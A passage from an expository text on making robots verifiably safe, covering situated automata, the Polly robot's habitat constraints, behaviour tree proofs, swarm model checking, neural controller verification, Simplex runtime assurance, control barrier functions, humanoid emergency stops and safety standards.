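Three hundred trials without a failure put an upper bound on a robot's likely failure rate, but only in conditions like those of the trials. A proof can cover every situation in a stated set, including ones nobody has tried. To prove something about Shakey, an engineer could start from the robot's own world model. Allen and Genghis had no such model, so the engineer has to describe the surroundings and prove that the robot will behave properly in any world that fits that description. In the earlier thermostat argument, for example, the engineer supplied the leak rate and the limits on the weather. Leslie Kaelbling explains in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents* that the usual models of program correctness do not directly suit situated agents, because what matters is how the agent is connected to its environment.

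### Information in a machine's state

Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein developed situated automata theory to describe this connection. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) defined a machine's knowledge as a correlation between its state and that of its environment. Researchers often took "the machine knows that p" to mean instead that the machine stores a sentence stating p or can derive one.

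Let S be the set of all situations that can arise, and x(s) the value of some part of the machine in situation s. In situation s, x carries the information that p if

$$p \text{ holds in every } s' \in S \text{ for which } x(s') = x(s)$$

Somebody who knew S and could see only the value of x would then be entitled to conclude p.

Suppose a warehouse cart has a bumper across its front that closes a switch when anything presses it. Let b be 1 when the switch is closed and 0 when it is open. The engineer lists three possible situations: nothing is touching the cart (b = 0), a box is touching its front (b = 1), or a wall is touching its front (b = 1). Something is touching the front in both situations where b is 1, so that value carries the information that there is an obstacle, but not whether it is a box or a wall. The value 0 carries the information that nothing is touching the cart.

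One more bit, m, gives the cart a memory. The bit turns on when the bumper closes and stays on while the cart backs away by 20 centimetres. The bumper is open again by then, but if objects stay where they are, m carries the information that there is an obstacle within 20 centimetres. The cart has no map and no sensor that can detect the obstacle at that distance. If the obstacle was a person who has since stepped aside, m is still on even though the way is clear.

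If someone installs a workbench whose top juts out 60 centimetres above the floor, the cart's mast can hit the edge while the bumper touches nothing. This adds a fourth situation to the list, in which there is contact but b = 0. An open switch therefore no longer carries the information that nothing is touching the cart, even though the cart is unchanged and the switch still works. A closed switch still carries the information that something is touching the cart.

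The definition is strict, since a single exception in S, however rare, removes the information. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) shows that the properties of this kind of knowledge depend "crucially, and in subtle ways" on assumptions about the system, including some about the machine's own actions. If the cart reverses only after a bump, backward-turning wheels carry the information that it has hit something. If an engineer adds a parking routine that also reverses the cart, the wheels no longer carry that information. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) makes the general point that a designer can deduce more from a signal when the rest of the system is more constrained. Anyone who adds a behaviour therefore has to recheck what the old signals mean.

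### From a description to a circuit

Rosenschein also wrote a program, RULER, that derives a machine from a description of its environment. The web page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* quotes Kaelbling's example. The programmer specifies that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that rain always makes the ground wet, and that the ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The programmer then asks for an output bit that is on only when the ground is wet. RULER does all the reasoning in advance and produces a small circuit, which updates its output in a fixed time and contains no logical formulas.

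The proof that such a circuit works starts with a stored value that the designer has chosen to be true of the world. If the stored value and the input are both true at one moment, the description of how the world changes determines what must be true at the next. The circuit then stores a value that implies no more than that, so the new value is also true. Repeating this step shows that the stored value is true at every later moment.

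This proof assumes that the inputs are accurate and that the description is correct. The circuit's output would be wrong under an awning, for example, where rain does not make the ground wet. RULER can establish that the circuit follows from the description, but someone has to check the description itself by observing the world.

The method has a property that Brooks's robots lacked. If one component carries the information that p and another carries the information that q, the two together carry the information that both are true. Engineers can therefore develop components separately and still know what information the combination carries about the world. The robot's actions may still not work well together, which was Brooks's main worry.

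The property also fails when sensor readings give only probabilities. Suppose that out of 1,000 bumper presses, 900 come from obstacles and 100 from jolts as the cart crosses a door sill. A press alone then indicates an obstacle with 90 per cent probability. A tilt sensor fires during 95 of the jolts and 5 of the collisions, so when both sensors fire, the probability of an obstacle is only 5 per cent. Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, dealt with this by having the designer state limits on a probability that hold whatever the other components detect, which requires the designer to make yet another assumption about the world.

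RULER ran on several small examples, mostly of tracking objects. Programmers could easily write descriptions that RULER took impractically long to analyse. Stopping it early still gave a correct circuit, but one that carried less information.

### Polly's habitat

Ian Horswill, who had worked with Brooks on an earlier robot, listed such assumptions so that people could check them. *Polly* (Horswill, 1993) describes a robot that patrolled the seventh floor of MIT's AI laboratory and offered visitors a tour. Visitors accepted by waving a foot, because the robot's camera pointed at the floor. The robot stored 32 descriptions of landmarks with rough coordinates, but it avoided obstacles using only the current camera image. It took 15 images a second, each 64 pixels wide and 48 high.

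*Specialization of Perceptual Processes* (Horswill, 1994) derives Polly's obstacle avoidance from a more general system that would measure distances by comparing pictures from two cameras. To choose which way to turn, a robot only needs to know which side has more free floor, so any measure that increases with distance will do. On a flat floor, distant objects appear higher in the picture, so one camera is enough as long as every object rests on the floor. The laboratory's carpet had no visible texture, so Polly could tell objects from floor by working up each column of the picture until it reached a pixel that differed noticeably from its neighbours.

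Horswill called the properties that justify these shortcuts "habitat constraints". He pointed out that the general system needs some too. It cannot match features on a blank carpet, so it must assume that the floor is flat wherever it finds no features.

A little geometry shows what happens when an object does not rest on the floor. Let H be the height of the camera, h the height of the object's lowest edge and z its true distance. The edge appears at the same height in the picture as a point on the floor at a distance of

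$$z_{\text{apparent}} = \frac{H}{H-h}\,z$$

Polly's camera was about 60 centimetres up, and the robot treated its path as blocked when something appeared to be within about 90 centimetres. A shelf 40 centimetres off the floor would look three times as far away as it was, so Polly would have come within 30 centimetres of it before reacting. This is the same problem as with the workbench, but here the engineer can calculate the error in advance.

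Horswill predicted from his analysis that Polly should get around any building with corridors, plain carpets and obstacles that rest on the floor. He tested this by taking the robot to other floors and to Brown University without changing its settings. It worked on every floor of its own building except the ninth and the basement, which had shiny linoleum. The table lists some of Polly's requirements and what happened when they did not hold.

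| Polly's shortcut | What it required | What happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Treat visible texture as an obstacle | A plain, matt carpet in even light | Polly braked for ceiling lights reflected in linoleum and for bands of sunlight |
| Treat a lack of texture as free floor | Enough light and contrast to show every obstacle's edge | At Brown, Polly sometimes drove into walls in dim corridors |
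| Compare a place with a stored picture | The same view on every visit | Heading west, Polly did not recognise the kitchen after someone moved the water bottles |

According to Horswill, Polly was one of the best-tested robots of its kind. Its obstacle avoidance ran for several hundred hours, and by spring 1993 it had given over a hundred tours. In three of five long runs, which lasted up to 90 minutes, it worked without a fault until somebody stopped it. In the last run it completed about thirty laps and made three errors. A shadow under new, dimmer lights pushed it off course once, and morning sun through open office doors twice made it stop and look for a way around. On one of those two occasions it tried to enter an office and grazed the doorway.

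Horswill gave no failure rate because he thought a figure such as "fails 2% of the time" had no clear meaning outside the building where it was measured. His list is more useful for moving the robot to a new building, because a caretaker who has never seen the program can check whether the carpet is plain and whether any shelves stick out. But the sunlight depended on the time of day and on which doors were open, so a check made the evening before would have missed it. The list also covers only what Horswill analysed, which did not include the motor battery failure that ended the last run.

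### Behaviour trees

Horswill's method covers what a robot can perceive. Engineers also need to know whether a robot will stay safe when they add a behaviour, and Brooks could not guarantee that it would. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017) partly answer this question in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*.

A behaviour tree has actions and conditions at the ends of its branches. A program sends a signal called a tick down from the top many times a second, and each node that receives it returns "success", "failure" or "running". A Sequence node ticks its children from left to right and moves on only when one has succeeded, as in opening a door and then walking through it. A Fallback node moves on only when one has failed, as in trying the front door and then the back door. Because the tree checks its conditions again at every tick, a robot that loses a ball on the way to a bin can go back for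 it, even if nobody wrote a rule for losing the ball.

Colledanchise and Ögren show that a Fallback can reproduce a subsumption architecture. Their example has one controller that stops an overheated robot, one that recharges it and one that does everything else. The controllers are placed under a Fallback in that order, and each returns "running" when it needs control and "failure" when it does not. The tree therefore always runs the highest-priority controller that needs control.

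This covers only a simplified version of Brooks's design, in which one controller at a time drives the motors. Allen's wandering layer used the push from obstacles that a lower layer had calculated, but a Fallback doesn't let one behaviour read another's internal signals. That restriction is partly why trees are easier to analyse. Putting the safety behaviour first also avoids a weakness in Allen, whose upper layers could switch off the reflex that stopped it from hitting things.

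The main safety result concerns a Sequence of two behaviours. The first protects the robot from some region of states, such as an empty battery. It returns "success" when the robot is far enough from that region, and the second behaviour then does the work. Colledanchise and Ögren prove that the combination never enters the forbidden region under these conditions:

- From any of its permitted starting states, the first behaviour avoids the forbidden region and reaches a success state in a limited time.
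- Every state the robot can reach within a distance d of a success state is a permitted starting state.
- The second behaviour never changes the robot's state by as much as d in one step.

The second behaviour runs only when the robot is in a success state. If one of its steps takes the robot out of the success states, the robot ends up within d of them, in a permitted starting state. The first behaviour then takes over at the next tick and keeps the robot safe.

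In the book's example, the robot can be up to 100 units from its charger. It heads back when its battery falls to 20 per cent, moving one unit and using 0.1 percentage points of charge in each 10-second step. The other behaviour can do anything, as long as it changes the state by less than 5 per step. In the worst case, that behaviour leaves the robot 100 units away with just over 15 per cent charge. The journey back takes 100 steps and uses 10 percentage points, so the robot arrives with more than 5 per cent left.

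This result is strong because it holds even if the second behaviour is a neural network that nobody understands. The engineer needs only a limit on how much it can change in one step and on how far away it can take the robot. Colledanchise and Ögren note that a robot free to travel any distance could run out of power on the way back. The proof also requires a clear route, a working charger and a battery in good condition. If the battery ages until each step uses 0.2 points, the journey back takes 20 points and the robot may be stranded. The tree does not check for this, but a technician can by measuring the battery.

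The result also does not protect all behaviours equally. If an engineer gives the reflex that stops the robot at obstacles priority over the battery behaviour, a box left in the robot's path can hold it there until the battery is empty. The proof still covers the reflex, but the battery guarantee no longer holds.

Fallbacks can also let a robot recover from more states, as a larger basin of attraction does for a walker. The book's humanoid first tries to walk home. If it is not standing, it tries to stand up from sitting, and if it is not sitting either, it sits up. Sitting up leaves it ready to stand, and standing up leaves it ready to walk. Sitting up takes at most 10 seconds, standing up at most 4, and walking half a metre at 0.1 metres per second takes 5, so the robot is home within 19 seconds. The book gives 24 because it divides 0.5 by 0.1 and gets 10. The 24-second limit still holds,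 but such errors are one reason people use computers to check proofs.

*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for behaviour trees. The user writes the tree and the requirements in a formal language. These can include requirements about what happens over time, such as "whenever the bumper closes, the motors eventually stop". The tool translates the tree for nuXmv, a program (a model checker) that determines whether a requirement holds in every possible run of a system. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) instead describes how to generate a tree that is certain to meet given requirements. In both cases people still have to write requirements that rule out everything they want to avoid.

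### Checking a swarm

A model checker can also analyse robots that affect one another. For example, two robots on a line can detect each other when they are at most 3 cells apart. Before each move, a robot checks whether it is in contact with the other, and turns round if it has lost contact since its last check. It then moves one cell. The requirement is that the robots always regain contact after losing it.

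If both robots check at the same moment and then move at the same time, the requirement holds whenever they start in contact. Robots heading the same way stay the same distance apart. If they are heading apart, they lose contact at the same moment, both turn round and are back in range one move later.

Real robots do not share a perfect clock, so the checker should also cover runs in which one robot sometimes moves twice before the other moves. In the run below, robot A starts at cell 3 heading right and robot B starts at cell 0 heading left.

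| Move | Robot | Action | A's cell | B's cell | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Continues right | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | B | Turns round, moves right | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | B | Continues right | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | A | Continues right | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | A | Continues right | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | B | Turns round, moves left | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | A | Turns round, moves left | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Both robots are now heading left and out of contact. If they take turns moving, the gap alternates between 5 and 4 forever, and neither turns round because neither is newly out of contact. They still follow the same rule and move equally often in the long run. The proof failed because it rested on an assumption about their clocks, which an engineer can test only by measuring the timing of the real machines.

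Larger swarms are hard to check because the number of combined states grows fast. On a floor of 100 cells, a robot with four possible headings and one bit of memory has 100 × 4 × 2 = 800 states. Each additional robot multiplies the total by 800.

| Robots | Combined states |
|---|---|
| 1 | 800 |
| 2 | 640,000 |
| 3 | 512 million |
| 4 | about 410 billion |
| 10 | about 10²⁹ |

Checkers such as nuXmv can handle large sets of states at once, which helps but does not stop the growth in the number of states. The engineer can also leave details out of the model. If the robots are identical, the engineer can count how many are doing each job instead of tracking which ones. Ten robots with four possible jobs have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combined states, but only 286 different counts. The smaller model contains no positions, however, so it cannot show whether a robot has become cut off from the others.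 It is accurate only if the robots' positions do not affect how they change jobs, and somebody has to check that by watching the swarm.

### Learned controllers

A trained neural network is a fixed calculation, so it is possible to prove things about its output. A very small one might set a robot's speed v, in metres per second, from its distance d to the nearest obstacle, in metres:

$$v = \max(0,\, d-0.5) - \max(0,\, d-2.5)$$

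Each "max" is one unit of the network, and a unit is off when its output is zero. If d is 0.5 or less, both units are off and the speed is zero. This proves that the network commands a stop at every distance up to half a metre, which no number of trials could prove.

It is harder to prove that the speed never exceeds 2. A quick method calculates the range of each unit separately. For distances between 3 and 4 metres, the first unit gives between 2.5 and 3.5 and the second between 0.5 and 1.5, so this method can only prove that the speed never exceeds 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. In fact, the speed is always exactly 2 when both units are on, because both depend on the same distance. A proof of this has to consider which units are on together. Two units have at most four on-off combinations, thirty have about a billion, and three hundred have about 10⁹⁰. A good verification program can rule out many combinations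 without examining each one, but this growth still makes large networks much harder to verify than small ones.

A proof about the network also has to include its timing before it holds for the robot, because the same network can keep the robot clear of a wall at one update rate and drive it into the wall at another. Suppose the robot changes speed instantly and is approaching a stationary wall. If the network updates the speed ten times a second, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the half-metre mark, so the robot never crosses it. If the network updates only every 1.3 seconds, a robot 2.5 metres from the wall travels at 2 metres per second for 1.3 seconds and hits it.

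Cameras make proofs even harder. Each colour picture that OpenVLA receives consists of 150,528 numbers. Even with unlimited computing power, an engineer would still have to state what to prove. "An obstacle is within half a metre" is a simple condition on a distance sensor, but nobody can write an equally simple formula for all the pictures that contain a child. An engineer could state and try to prove that slightly brightening a picture leaves the command unchanged, but this would not show that the original command was safe.

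For now, it is more practical to prove things about the simpler program around the network. BehaVerify accepts neuro-symbolic behaviour trees, which combine neural networks with ordinary conditions and actions. Serbinowska and colleagues report that engineers have used it on several autonomous robots, including to verify monitors that check a robot as it runs. Such a monitor can be far smaller than the network, so an engineer may be able to prove that it reacts correctly to every possible reading. But if its only reading comes from the cart's bumper, it won't prevent the mast from hitting the workbench.

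## Automatic limits on what a robot may do, and how to stop it

In the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches the neural network controlling a robot and switches to a simpler controller that engineers have verified if the robot gets too close to a limit. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha explains the principle with an example about sorting. A programmer has a slow sorting program that has been proved to work and a much faster one that is too complicated to verify. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, remove or alter any. A checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The answer is therefore always right, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

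A robot's commands are harder to check, because there may be no agreed correct answer to compare them with. Sha tests whether the simple controller could still recover after a command had taken effect. Commands that fail this test are blocked before they reach the motors, and all others are allowed through. The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its main control program is complex and was new when the aircraft was introduced, while its second program uses control laws from the older 747. The main program should keep the aircraft in conditions that the second could handle.

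*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can start from it and keep the machine within its limits from then on. A machine can leave the recoverable states before it breaks any limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time. The simple controller must therefore take over while the state is still recoverable, with a margin for how far the machine can move between checks. A three-layer robot also combines simple and complex programs, but its simple layer does the ordinary work, whereas the simple controller in Simplex takes over only when the complex one risks leaving the recoverable states.

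The switch can work without identifying why the main controller is failing. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers do not need to verify a filter of this type again when they change the main controller. This is a considerable advantage for robots that use learned models, because developers replace those models often.

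### A rover with a neural network

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried the arrangement on a rover that could reach about 3 metres per second, in a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. A small neural network, trained in simulation, set the rover's speed and turning rate from three distances measured by a laser scanner. As the rover neared an obstacle, the trusted controller capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1 metre per second, and then stopped it, each at a set distance from the obstacle. A person then had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

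When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the controller ordered a stop within the tenth of a second between scans. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training. The trusted controller slowed the rover whenever it got too close to a wall, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop.

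The protection was weaker at the sides than in front. The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, so large side zones would have kept stopping the rover needlessly. Nesti and colleagues made these zones smaller and relied partly on the network's normal top speed of 1 metre per second, a limit that the simulated attack removed.

People switch off safety systems that intervene needlessly. The designers of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, and they let the pilot turn the system off. To find out when it should act, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers then set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained in which it could still save the aircraft. Waiting this long helped pilots accept the system, but it left little room for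 error.

Designers also have to decide when to return control to the main controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the simple controller traditionally keeps control permanently after a switch, which is safe but may leave the robot unable to do its job. Switching back as soon as the danger has passed can make the two controllers alternate rapidly. Requiring a person's approval, as on the rover, avoids this but takes up the person's time.

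The guarantee also depends on the trusted parts continuing to run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault could crash the switch or the simple controller, and the original design did not protect against that. Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the safety programs in separate virtual machines on one board, and connected only the network's virtual machine to the internet. Sha suggests building the trusted controller into a chip, where operating-system faults cannot affect it.

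### How fast a robot may move

A robot moving at speed v and braking at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. To stop within the clear distance ahead, d, its speed must not exceed √(2bd). If it can brake at 2 m/s² and has 1 metre clear, its limit is √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2 m/s.

This assumes that the brakes act at once. If there is a delay of τ seconds between an obstacle's appearance and the start of braking, the robot first travels a further distance vτ. It must therefore satisfy

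$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d, \quad \text{so} \quad v \le -b\tau + \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 + 2bd}$$

| Delay before braking | Maximum speed with 1 metre clear |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m/s |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.81 m/s |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.24 m/s |
| 1 second | 0.83 m/s |

The delay in this formula is the response time of the filter and the brakes, not of the main controller. A large language model may take seconds to choose a movement, but a filter that checks the distance ten times a second can still stop the robot promptly.

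A person walking towards the robot uses up some of the clear distance. If they walk at 1 m/s, the robot's maximum speed, with the half-second delay, falls from 1.24 to 0.45 m/s. The filter guarantees only that the robot will have stopped by the time they meet, so the person could still walk into it.

### Control barrier functions

A switch that waits until the last moment and then brakes as hard as possible is safe, but Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt interventions wear out motors and are unpleasant for passengers. A control barrier function lets a filter intervene gradually. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrates the method on cruise control and lane keeping in cars.

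The designer chooses a quantity h that is zero or more in every safe state and negative in the others. For the braking robot, a natural choice is the distance it would have left over after an emergency stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where α is a positive number that the designer sets. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it shrinks, it must fall more and more slowly, and when it reaches zero it may not fall at all. In the words of *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023), the controller "does not allow the system to leave the safe set" at its boundary. A robot that starts with h at zero or above therefore keeps it there, as long as the equations describe the robot correctly.

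To turn the condition into a limit on commands, let u be the acceleration the main controller requests, with negative values for braking. As the robot approaches a stationary obstacle, d falls at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u. So h changes at the rate −v − vu/b, and the condition becomes

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

The table applies this to a robot travelling at 2 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s², with α set to 1 per second.

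| Clear distance | Distance left after a stop (h) | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | Accelerating at up to 1 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | Keeping the same speed, or slowing |
| 2 m | 1 m | Braking at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 1 m | 0 m | Braking at the full 2 m/s² |

The filter passes permitted commands from the main controller through unchanged and replaces any other command with the nearest permitted one. For a robot with many joints, the filter finds the nearest permitted combination by solving a small optimisation problem. Raising α lets the robot get closer at a given speed before the filter intervenes. With α at 2, it could keep its speed of 2 m/s until it was 2 metres away.

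This filter never requires the robot to brake harder than it can, because the limit on u is never below −b while h is zero or more. For any other robot, a designer has to show that some available command always satisfies the filter's condition, since otherwise the filter provides no protection. This is much harder to show for a walking robot, which can push against the ground only where its feet are.

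### What the filter has to know

The braking filter needs only the distance to the obstacle, the robot's speed and the braking rate, so it treats a wall and a child identically. These quantities make the filter an explicit world model, but a very small one, which is consistent with Brooks's view that a robot can do without a complete model. The main controller need not represent any of these quantities and could be a network like OpenVLA, which has no component for measuring distance.

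An error in any of those few numbers can break the guarantee. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and its sensor reports 1 metre clear when there is only 0.7. It brakes at its full 2 m/s² and still hits the obstacle at √(4 − 2 × 2 × 0.7), or about 1.1 m/s. If the distance is right but a wet floor halves the braking, it hits at about 1.4 m/s. If the sensor misses a glass door, the filter does not brake.

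Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee is invalid when the machine differs significantly from the model on which the guarantee is based. One remedy is to calculate the speed limit from the worst values that the engineer considers possible. If the distance reading may be 10 centimetres too long and the braking rate may be as low as 1.5 m/s², the limit falls from 2 m/s to √(2 × 1.5 × 0.9), or 1.64 m/s. Nesti and colleagues set their rover's speed limits by experiment because its wheels slid on the corridor floor. They also kept the camera out of the safety system because estimating distance from pictures is less accurate than measuring it with a laser.

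A filter may also cause a harm it does not measure. Full braking protects the person in front of a delivery robot, but it could spill the robot's cargo of soup on someone beside it. The F-16's designers dealt with similar conflicts by listing situations, such as landing and aerial refuelling, in which the automatic manoeuvre must not start.

### Robots that simulate their next actions

A braking filter checks only whether the robot will hit something. It cannot help with a danger that the robot did not create, such as a person about to fall into a hole. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu described experiments in which they gave a robot a fuller model so that it could deal with such cases.

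They used small wheeled robots in an arena where one patch of floor represented a hole. One robot had what they called a consequence engine, a program that repeatedly simulated about thirty possible next actions and predicted what would happen to the robot and any others nearby after each one. The other robots represented people, and could avoid collisions but could not detect the hole. If the "person" would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action least harmful to the person, even at some risk to itself.

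On its own, the robot drove across the arena and avoided the hole. When a second robot, standing in for a person, headed for the hole, the first robot left its route and drove into the second robot's path, and the second robot turned aside to avoid a collision. The researchers then sent two of these stand-ins towards the hole at once. In 14 of 33 trials, the robot saved neither. In most of the others it saved one, and in a few it saved both.

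The failures came largely from hesitation. The robot kept remaking its decision instead of committing to the rescue it had begun. A small change in position could make the other person look more urgent, so the robot turned round and lost time. A robot that tossed a coin and kept to the result would probably have saved one person more often.

Winfield's robot uses an explicit world model for safety, but the model covers only the next few seconds in a small arena. Engineers could inspect each prediction and the rule that ranked the results. The robot's hesitation, however, emerged from repeated decisions in a moving scene, so they could not have foreseen it from the rule alone. A braking filter avoids this problem because it has only one emergency action and never has to choose whom to help.

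### Stopping a machine that has to balance

For most wheeled robots, cutting the power is a safe last resort. Spring-loaded brakes close when the power goes off and stop the robot, which stays upright. Engineers call this immediate removal of power a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the power stays on while the motors bring the machine to a controlled halt, and is then cut.

A balancing robot stays upright only while its motors are working. If a stiff, uniform pole of length L topples from upright, its top hits the floor at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pole 1.7 metres tall, this is about 7 m/s, or 25 kilometres an hour. A humanoid robot would partly fold at the knees and hips and might land more slowly, but it could still injure anyone it fell on.

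Nesti and colleagues faced a small version of this problem in their other experiment, in which a motor balanced a pole on a rotating arm. They couldn't simply switch the motor off, because the pole would fall. Instead, they used a simpler balancing program as the trusted controller. When a strong disturbance put the pole at risk of falling under the neural network's control, the system switched to the simpler program while that program could still recover the pole's balance. Once the pole was steady, the neural network took over again. A walking robot needs a similar backup, which will work only if the robot's motors and sensors do.

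Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company changed the safety system of Digit, a humanoid that moves goods in factories and warehouses. The third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new danger, because the robot fell if it lost communication with the controller. They moved the controller on board, where it can intervene if the main software makes a bad decision, and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power after someone presses the button until Digit can stop without falling over. This works only if the robot can still balance, so there may be no safe way to stop it if a leg motor has failed.

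### Walking humanoids near people

Brooks argued in 2025 that full-sized walking humanoids are not safe to be near. Today's humanoids are stiff, and when they start to tip, powerful motors pump energy into their limbs to keep them balanced. If the robot recovers, its legs push that energy back into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds, but if it falls, they may swing freely and hit whatever is in the way. A reader suggested cutting the motors as soon as the robot detects a fall. Brooks replied that the limbs would still be moving at high speed and could injure someone.

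People who have stood beside half-sized humanoids may underestimate the danger of full-sized ones. Doubling every length multiplies the mass by eight, so moving the limbs with the same acceleration takes, by Brooks's estimate, at least eight times the energy. A fall releases sixteen times the energy, because the heavier body also drops twice as far. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized robot while it walks, and says he was much too close to a Digit when it fell.

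Brooks runs a company that sells wheeled robots, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the physics does not depend on that interest. He also predicts that walking humanoids will not be certified to work among people until someone builds a much safer kind. That prediction is less certain. In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that all earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers, and cautions that legged humanoids are less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people than similar wheeled machines.

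When Digit 5 detects people, it avoids them, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a company video in which the robot drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner. Although the posture looks like fear, it makes mechanical sense because a robot that is already low has less far to fall.

Sitting down takes time, however. If it takes 2 seconds and a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the robot must detect them at least 3 metres away to finish before they arrive. Someone who comes round a corner 1.5 metres away would reach the robot halfway through the movement.

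Detecting the person at all is harder. Digit 5 uses AI algorithms to recognise people, and a proof about the filter does not cover mistakes those algorithms make. Suppose the system misses one approach in 10,000. If a warehouse has 150 robots and people approach each one 50 times a day, the robots will miss somebody about three times every four days. Most of these misses would be harmless, because a robot can hurt someone only if it is moving or falling. But confirming this miss rate by testing alone would again take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Agility Robotics accepts that developers must measure how often such systems fail and keep monitoring them in use.

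In a lawsuit filed in California in November 2025, Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure, alleged that one of its robots had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also said he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. One side's account of a single event is weak evidence of how often humanoids fail, but a robot that can damage steel could injure a person without falling over.

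### Safety standards

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, published the third edition of Part 1 in February 2025, and CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025) replaced the 2011 edition in Europe. The standard does not cover places open to the public.

Existing standards do not fully cover a humanoid robot in a factory. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply to industrial sites. The engineering association IEEE (2025) reports that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without active control.

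An international group is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that could become unstable without power. It covers robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft under review. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it will not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, which would rule out a humanoid that somebody steers remotely. A second part will cover how companies install the robots for particular jobs.

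Until the standard is finished, manufacturers can mean several things when they call a humanoid safe around people. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the roboticist Melonee Wise distinguishes collaborative safety, which lets a person and a robot handle the same object at the same time, from cooperative safety, which lets them share a space without handling the same objects. Agility claims only cooperative safety for Digit 5, so its claim does not cover tasks such as helping somebody out of bed.

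Novanta, which takes part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development of the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years. On that schedule, it will appear in mid-2028, nearly two years after Agility unveiled a humanoid meant to work without barriers.

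## What human overseers can see, and what the law requires

People who have just stopped a robot usually want to know what it was doing and why. Shakey's supervisors could read its plan, but Brooks's robots had no plan or stated goal. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks wrote that such a robot is just a collection of competing behaviours, and that only the observer attributes central control to it. Müller regards this rejection of central control as the distinctive part of the proposal, and argues that Brooks's systems contain as much or as little representation as those of traditional AI.

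If Brooks is right, "Herbert is going home because it wants to deliver the can" is the observer's summary and isn't stored anywhere in Herbert. A more dependable explanation identifies the behaviour in control, the sensor reading that triggered it and the reason no other behaviour overrode it. Here, Herbert followed its rules for the return journey because its fingers were holding something. Someone with the robot's wiring diagram and a record of its signals could work this out, but a visitor in the corridor had neither.

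### Watching a robot with and without a display

In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson tested whether people would understand an unfamiliar robot better if they could see which behaviour was in control. Their robot, R5, was a small, cheap tracked vehicle that searched an area for people. It had six "drives", each with a priority and a condition that triggered it.

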